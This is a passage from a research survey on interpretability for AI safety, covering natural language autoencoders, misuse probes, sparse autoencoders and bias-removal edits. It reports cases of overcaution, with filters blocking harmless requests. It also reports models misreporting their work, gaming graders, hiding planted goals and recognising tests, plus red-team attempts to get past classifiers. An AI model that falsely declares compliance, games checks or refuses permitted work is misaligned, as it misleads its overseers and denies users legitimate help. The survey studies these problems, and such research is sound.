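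The DeepMind team sees this as a strong argument for trying simple methods first. The researchers repaired a broken evaluation although they had a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5. The team doesn't count the project as mechanistic interpretability, but it thinks people from that field were the right ones to do it because they were used to working with model internals.

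Someone who favours general understanding can answer that the method works only because networks represent many concepts as directions, which people learned from research with no safety problem in mind. Gao's worry about methods that nobody understands also applies, since nobody knows *how* the model recognises a test. Both points are fair, but the fact about directions is simple and fairly old, so it doesn't show that the much more expensive search for a full dictionary of features was worth it.

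Developers can reduce a model's awareness of being tested without intervening on its internals. For the model organism that emits a marker when it detects a likely test, telling the model that the situation was real worked better than steering. Another option is to make the tests more realistic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations, estimated awareness fell or stayed level on every one, though several differences were within noise. The DeepMind team expects sufficiently realistic tests to be very difficult to write in the long run. If so, steering will matter more as models improve.

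### Turning activations into English and back

The separate tool in the Opus 4.6 experiment was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the kind of decoder that revealed that Mythos 5.1 had invented its game results. Unlike an SAE, which is limited to a fixed dictionary, an NLA produces a description in ordinary English.

It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to reproduce h. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it and the reward is lower.

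This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The finished NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average activation and 100% means perfect reconstruction.

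Anthropic first used NLAs on Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote entirely in English and the model replied in Russian. The NLA showed that the model represented the user as Russian well before the first obvious cue, a mention of vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't change the outcome. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and found that somebody had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for this representation.

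In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and references to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A different method, which traces the causal effect of SAE features on the output, confirmed that the model had relied on a precomputed answer.

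A case from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like real deception. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable declaring that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Anyone could have caught the false statement by comparing the code with the declaration. The NLA added a motive, which is harder to check.

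*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs are now common in audits before release. It also mentions that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found the model apparently reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. In all of these cases, Anthropic used the NLA descriptions to explain a behaviour or to decide where to look next, and never as the sole basis for deciding whether a model was fit for release.

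Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the planted goal. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text, without the fake documents, and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE didn't help, but with the NLA the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read that this was an instance of "known reward model biases".

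This is the strongest result for internals on a hidden goal, but it has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it had the fake study in its weights. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the fake documents, searching was enough and the NLA added nothing. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the win rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

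### How much of the description is invented?

NLAs often produce false claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training didn't reduce them. In one example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's output for a text about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text referred to a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

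These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. An auditor cares most about claims that describe what the model believes, and nobody can look those up.

The same problem affects the evidence on awareness of being tested. The Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations mentioned this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model's own output never expressed it. They mentioned it in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. The rate also changed in the expected direction under steering and with more realistic prompts. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation encoding only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. None of the tests distinguishes recognizing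 that a prompt looks like a test from believing that one is being tested.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an informative description either, although *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that it is the main criterion users apply. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a very similar tool. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining what it represents.

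An NLA may also just be rewriting the text that the model is reading. The best counterevidence comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran NLAs on twelve such models and found the secret word in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. This isn't conclusive, because an attentive reader might guess some of the words from the hints, but the NLAs were trained on the original models, before those models were taught a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) likewise recovered the word for most of its test models by describing the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's.

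Bazzani and Mossing tried to measure what the descriptions add to the text. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge things such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, so the NLA was drawing out knowledge that the model had but couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for the descriptions to add. Developers auditing a small model can often use a stronger model to read the text. They don't have that option when auditing the strongest model in the world, so an NLA could be most valuable there.

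They also report a clear negative result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Auditors often want to make this kind of prediction, for instance when they ask whether a model would have behaved differently without a hint.

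Some of the errors look fixable. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Extending ordinary training didn't reliably help, because some kinds of useful information disappeared from the descriptions even as reconstruction improved.

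### Nanda's argument about reliability

Like Amodei, Nanda used to expect more from internals than from behaviour, because a deceptive AI can say anything but would probably find it much harder to fake its computations. Nanda now thinks that people who argue this way take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has no equally serious ones. The best interpretability tools leave errors that nobody knows how to remove, and superposition makes activations hard to read even in a model that isn't hiding anything.

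Nanda's more general reason for doubt is that people can rarely be very confident about any complicated property of a complicated system across unpredictable situations. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda thinks neither approach will reach that level for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, but isn't sure and doesn't try to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

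Even a good detector couldn't be used to certify that a model never lies. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of honest answers. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 95 deceptive ones, miss 5, and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. The probe would still be very useful for deciding which answers to examine more closely.

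So the argument counts against the strong claim but not the modest one. Nanda still sees a use for interpretability because it may make different mistakes from black-box methods and can improve those methods. It could also help with powerful systems short of superintelligence, which are probably easier to check but could still be very dangerous. Even for these, Nanda would probably start with another method, such as having a second model read the system's written reasoning.

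### A test that would settle it

Looking at internals has so far added little to the best black-box methods for finding planted behaviours, and has sometimes made the results worse. It has helped most clearly by explaining behaviour that people had already noticed in real models, such as the Russian replies, and by repairing a test that a model could recognise as a test. Both contributions came from general methods that required very little knowledge of how the particular model worked.

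The auditing experiments can't show how much of this came from the activations. An agent with an NLA gets hundreds of words of suggestions at every step, and even guesses can help an investigator. A fair test would need a placebo. One agent would read real NLA descriptions, and another would read descriptions written in the same style by a language model that had seen only the transcript. A third would get no descriptions but could spend the same money on more black-box questions. If the agent with the real descriptions did clearly better than the other two, the activations would have contributed something that a good reader of the transcript couldn't supply.

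The choice of target models matters at least as much. Some should have goals that no training document states, since an auditor could otherwise find the goal by searching the data or letting the model continue raw text. Some should have acquired their flaw as a side effect of ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Others should have no planted flaw, so that false alarms can be counted. AuditBench already provides 896 runs for each set of tools, but it covers only 14 behaviours, so a few unusual behaviours can decide the ranking. A better benchmark therefore needs more behaviours before more runs.

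To test general understanding rather than one more tool, the researchers would have to state how they think models represent deception before seeing the new models, then use that account to predict which probe will work on which kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues have some early evidence from synthetic data, where probes matched in advance to a known kind of deception often beat the baseline. But on the ten existing datasets, they picked the best probe only after seeing the results. Picking the best probe beforehand on datasets like those, with lies that nobody had used for training, would be good evidence that someone understands deception in these models well enough to be useful.

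## Robustness to misuse and unfamiliar inputs: what looking inside has added

Misuse probes are the strongest practical case for looking inside a model. Google has put them into production for its Gemini models, and Anthropic has tried a system built around one on real traffic to Claude. Misuse is an easier target for a probe than deception because a harmful request usually appears in the conversation itself, so experts can label examples without guessing what the model believes.

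### Why a probe costs almost nothing

The black-box way to catch misuse is to have a second language model read every conversation and judge whether it is harmful. Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), read only text. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

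A probe takes much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations the model already computes to answer. It only has to multiply each number in those activations by a weight and add up the results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count the operations for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

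### Anthropic's two-stage system

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether the system flags it. Developers can make the probe sensitive because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it examined.

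Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three that used only text. Paid testers tried to get past each of them.

| System | Compute, relative to the old system | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: separate text classifiers for input and output | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
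| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a text classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure, a fortyfold reduction in compute, compares the last row with the second. Much of that reduction comes from running the two text classifiers in sequence, and adding the probe reduces compute by a further factor of about eight. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the finished system adds about 1% extra compute.

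The table is much weaker evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in the system with the probe in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two text classifiers, they would have expected to find 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. The system with the probe also refused slightly more real traffic.

In a more informative test, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes.

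Some of that benefit may come from the choice of model rather than from looking inside it. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than the models behind the text classifiers, and different models often make different mistakes. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would be a fairer comparison, but running it on all traffic would cost far more.

### Probes in Gemini

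*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any detector to identify because they look a lot like the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems. The researchers compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The overall error in the table below is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

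| Detector | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary requests | Missed attacks in very long inputs | Missed attacks that a model had disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 33.87% |
| The probe they selected | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
| A simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

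The selected probe performs nearly as well as the two best Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to Flash, one of those two classifiers, the pair had a lower overall error than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that such a pair can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

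The simple probe failed on long inputs because it averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the result. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This risks false alarms, since a long harmless input has more chances to score high by accident. One design that relied on maximum scores wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless inputs, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe. Training on long inputs could also solve the problem, but it took 22 times the resources.

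None of these detectors would reliably stop a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### What the probe responds to

A probe might score well just by detecting alarming words, which a far simpler program could do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this on XSTest, a dataset in which both harmful and harmless prompts contain such words. The best text-only classifier, which used word counts and similar measures, had an AUROC of 0.728. Probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, so the activations contained useful information beyond the prompts' vocabulary.

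Much of the probes' advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors that neither kind of classifier had trained on. The word-based classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. For one model the lead was 0.03, which could be noise. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They seem to have learned partly how harmful requests sound, which differs between datasets.

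Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a related failure in detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule. Suppose the rule is to delete personal data within ninety days, and a company has kept some for four hundred. A detector correctly flags the case, but still flags it after the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Every fast detector they tested had this problem, whether it used text or activations. Slower, black-box detectors that reasoned step by step in writing avoided it.

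Sadhu and colleagues also built their own probe by averaging activations and tested it on eleven datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of the calibration. Its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as a model that only counted words. The two differed widely on individual datasets, with the probe ahead by 0.26 on a set of regulatory cases and behind by more than 0.3 on legal questions.

Probes sometimes do well on unfamiliar data. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that they beat trained detectors on such data by 0.39 to 11.37 points on average, though the task was recognising AI-written text. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a misuse probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work broadly.

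### The prediction that sparse autoencoders would do better

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a better account of the model's concepts would make probes more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the thousands of numbers that make up the model's activations, including patterns that are coincidences in the probe's training data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to break activations down into the concepts the model uses. The researchers therefore expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on concepts such as danger or violence and ignore the coincidences. They expected this to improve its performance on new data, even if it did no better on familiar data.

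They trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent, then tested them on requests from other datasets. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks absent from the training data, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming text. The ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on this unfamiliar set. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using around twenty features were almost perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new set, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

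Another experiment helps explain the result. The researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new set. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar inputs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 113 datasets. The two studies used different methods but share two authors, so they aren't entirely independent. The researchers simulated someone who tries five ordinary kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. Adding SAE probes to the options should have raised the final test scores if SAEs were useful, but the scores fell slightly under normal conditions. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when the researchers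 made the data scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

On eight datasets where the inputs changed after training, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. In one, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", made it seem more general than it was.

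Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. These probes outperformed ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, but on just 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

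### What the failed prediction counts against

This result matters more than an ordinary benchmark loss because the prediction came from a theory of what SAEs find. If the prediction had been right, research not aimed at misuse would have made misuse detectors more robust than the best task-specific tool. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in SAEs and picked a task where it thought they might have an edge, so the test is hard to dismiss as unfair.

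But the prediction depended on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. SAEs may fail to find the model's concepts. Even with a perfect SAE, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Or a probe limited to real concepts may still rely on ones that correlate with harm only in the training data. Smith and colleagues later became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe on new data, which makes the failure of SAE probes less informative.

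There is separate evidence against the first assumption. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs to find concepts than against the idea that networks contain concepts. The success of the ordinary linear probe even gives some support to the older, simpler idea that networks represent many concepts as directions.

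Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, based on their own result and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They didn't think their result alone justified the decision. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data. While preparing the experiment, they noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the harmless examples from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues before comparing the probes. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, because the other probes also benefited from data that SAEs had helped clean. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that people can find similar flaws by checking which texts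 an ordinary probe responds to most strongly. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, also see discovery as the best use of SAEs.

### Training methods that act on activations

Probes leave the model unchanged, but in 2024 researchers also developed ways to make the model safer by acting on its activations. Ordinary safety training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests. Circuit breaking instead trains the model to divert the activations that lead to a harmful answer before it can complete one. In latent adversarial training, which Casper helped to develop, trainers disturb the activations in ways that produce bad behaviour and teach the model to behave well anyway, so they don't have to find a prompt that causes each failure.

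*Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which circuit breaking did best among methods for resisting tampering, where someone retrains a downloadable model to remove its safeguards. Other researchers found that latent adversarial training could add to this resistance. By 2025, both were serious methods for open-weight models, where a misuse probe helps little because whoever runs the model can leave the probe out.

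*Deep Ignorance* uses both methods as baselines for filtering dangerous material from the training data, which needs no access to internals. It is hard to retrain a model to reveal something it never learned, whereas a safeguard added later has to suppress knowledge the model still has. Filtering suits specialised subjects such as biological weapons better than cybersecurity, where removing everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what a defender needs.

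Companies still need to monitor the models they run themselves, even with all of this training. Kramár and colleagues turned to probes because, they say, current training techniques aren't robust enough to prevent misuse on their own.

### Access to activations or understanding?

Building the production probes took access to activations, labelled examples and a lot of engineering, but nobody had to explain how Gemini or Claude represents a harmful request. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads every layer, so they did not have to work out which layers contain the relevant information.

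Kramár and colleagues automated part of the design work. They gave an ordinary probe to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, it had closed roughly half of the gap between the starting probe and the best one possible. Some of its designs resembled those the researchers had invented. The system relied only on the score and sometimes exploited flaws in it, so people still had to check the results.

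*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports another gain that someone could find by trial and error. Adding an instruction to classify the input made probes better at detecting malicious requests, even on benchmarks they weren't trained on. Much of the improvement remained when the instruction gave no real criterion, though naming the real one helped keep false alarms low.

General research on model internals supplied the simple idea behind misuse probes, as it did for the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For probes, the idea is that a weighted sum of activations can reveal what a model represents. The later search for a dictionary of concepts has not yet improved misuse probes.

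A deeper understanding of model internals could still do much to improve safeguards. Developers currently respond to gaps mainly by blocking more requests or training new classifiers. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than its earlier models, deliberately blocking some harmless cybersecurity requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. The margins can frustrate users in other subjects too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though Anthropic's filters later let it through. When Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

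Understanding how a model distinguishes attacks from ordinary defensive work might let developers catch a new kind of attack before labelled examples of it exist, without blocking more harmless requests. None of the probes described here has been shown to do that.

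## Bias and misgeneralization: what looking inside has added

Misuse detectors struggle with new attacks because nobody has labelled examples of them yet. Developers dealing with bias or misgeneralization often have plenty of examples, but the examples fit more than one rule. If every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a model trained to tell the two professions apart can go by gender alone without making a mistake on them. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of answers containing insecure code could learn to write insecure code or to be an assistant that wishes people harm, since both fit the data.

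The first failure is bias and the second is misgeneralization, but in both the model relies on something in its training data that it shouldn't. Both have remedies that don't require access to the model's internals. A developer can add examples on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers, such as biographies of female professors and male nurses, or instruct the model to ignore gender.

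### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked what a developer could do without such data. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Their method for repairing the classifier, SHIFT, has four steps.

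1. *Estimate what each feature does.* Switching off every sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature in turn and rerunning the model would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effect from a slope. If a feature has a value of 3, and raising it by 1 would raise the log-probability of the right answer by 0.2, then switching it off should lower that log-probability by about 0.6. The slope can change along the way, so they average it over ten points between the feature's value and zero.
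2. *Keep the features with large effects.* These form the circuit, which had 67 features.
3. *Have a person judge each one.* The researchers read texts that activated each feature and decided whether it had anything to do with profession. They rejected 55, including features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
4. *Set the rejected features to zero.* The developer can then train the classifier a little more on the same biased biographies, to recover any accuracy lost.

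The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column scores the classifier's answers as if they were guesses about gender, so 50% means it ignores gender. The last column gives its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased biographies | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, an earlier method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
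| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT came within three points of the classifier trained on balanced data, even for the worst group. A person supplied the missing information, knowing that gender shouldn't count and recognising it in the features. This probably explains why SAEs helped here and not in Smith and colleagues' misuse probes, where nobody went through the features and removed the irrelevant ones. The procedure also required features that a person could interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

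The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the model was tiny and the task had only two professions. Every method in the table works on the model's activations, so the comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternatives. A developer could delete names and pronouns before training, or ask a larger language model to rewrite half of the biographies with the genders swapped. The second option would produce nearly balanced data at very little cost.

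### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared a method that uses model internals with a black-box method. They asked language models whether to interview applicants, using pairs of résumés that differed only in details that signal race or gender. Earlier studies had found that telling models not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in simple tests, where the racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models they tested.

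The instruction stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and location, a culture description from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, and Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing this, but removing it made little difference to the commercial models they tested.

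When the bias would appear was hard to predict. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. In 63 cases, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

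Their alternative was to edit the activations of the open-weight models. They found a direction for each attribute by the usual averaging, but rescaled each number by how much it normally varies. Removing the resulting direction completely damaged some of the models badly, so they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups instead. If u is the direction, with length one, and b is the midpoint score, an activation v becomes

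v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the toy direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) separated male from female applicants, with average scores of 1.20 and 0.20. The edit moves every applicant's score on that direction to the midpoint, 0.70, regardless of what is in the résumé. An activation of (0.7, 0.9, 0.6) scores 0.90, so the edit subtracts 0.20 times the direction and leaves (0.58, 0.9, 0.44), which scores 0.70. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token in every layer, for race and gender at once.

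The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of short synthetic examples, yet the edit also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the directions capture something more general than names.

The edits' side effects varied between models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Orgad and colleagues hope that such "surgical" edits will let developers fix a flaw without the expense and side effects of retraining, a description that fits the Mistral Small result much better than the Gemma-3 12B one. They consider the edits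 not yet fully practical.

This is one of the clearest successes for work on internals across the four problems, though the comparison somewhat overstates the edit's advantage. The researchers averaged their results over four anti-bias instructions, and the gaps depended on the wording. A careful employer would test several instructions on its own job advertisements and keep the best. But it would have to repeat the tests whenever the advertisement changed, which the edit is meant to make unnecessary.

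A black-box test, swapping the names and counting the interviews, revealed the bias, and internals only helped to fix it. The edit covers only attributes that somebody has thought to measure, and Karvonen and Marks did not try it on age, disability, or more than two racial groups.

### Patient records

Similar methods have worked less well in medicine. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) first looked for where a model represents a patient's gender. When they asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

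They then copied the model's activation for the word "Male" from a simple sentence and inserted it where the model was reading the name of the disease. Inserting it at double strength in a single middle layer made every invented patient a man. Race was harder to control, apparently because the model represents it across more layers.

Turning a group that is 94% women into one that is all men shows that the researchers had found something the model uses, but it doesn't fix the bias. They used it to measure bias in a more realistic task, judging whether a patient with anxiety was at risk of depression. The model said yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted "female" into its internals than when they inserted "male", and about 8 points more often for "Black" than for "White". Stating the patient's group in the prompt instead gave gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points. The two methods therefore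 gave about the same estimate for gender. For race, the estimate from internals was nearly twice as large, but its margin of error was almost 6 points.

Unlike that study, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested a remedy against a baseline in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* In two small Gemma-2 models, they looked for the SAE feature that best predicted whether a hospital record belonged to a Black patient. It responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of answers saying that a patient might become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, though the models' explanations never mentioned race. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed that share by at most 9 points.

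When the models generated fictional patients, switching the feature off changed the results more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did. Black patients made up 88% of the smaller model's cocaine abuse cases originally, 64% with the instruction and 46% with the feature off. For gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids, the share was also highest originally and lowest with the feature off. A lower share isn't necessarily more accurate, though, since both of those conditions are more common among Black women.

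On realistic tasks, telling models not to make assumptions based on race worked better than switching off their race-related features. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models a hospital record or a description of a patient in pain, changed only the stated race, and measured how much the models' preference for "yes" over "no" shifted. The instruction significantly reduced this gap in four of five tests and over-corrected in the fifth, on cocaine abuse. Switching off all the race-related features did nothing in three tests and removed roughly a tenth and a sixth of the gap in the other two. Switching them off in five layers at once didn't help either.

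Editing internals may have worked for job applicants and failed for patients partly because the studies used different tools. Karvonen and Marks used plain directions throughout the model, while Ahsan and Wallace used SAE features in a few layers at most, and simple directions have worked better than SAE features on other problems too. Model size may also have mattered, since the Gemma-2 models were smaller, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Running Karvonen and Marks's edit on the hospital records would help separate these explanations.

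The other, more fundamental reason, Ahsan and Wallace suspect, is that the model's representation of race is entangled with medical concepts in realistic records. Ignoring race completely does little harm when screening résumés, but it may do some in medicine, because some conditions are more common in some groups, and removing everything that correlates with race could also remove useful medical information.

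SAEs were better at finding the problem than at fixing it. A doctor reading the model's explanations would have had no reason to suspect that it associated Black patients with violence, but the feature made the association visible. Ahsan and Wallace still had to write new feature labels from medical text, because the existing ones could be wrong in that setting. One feature labeled as vehicle repairs, for example, responded to replacement heart valves in hospital records.

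### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case of misgeneralization in recent language models is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, the model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice among the results.

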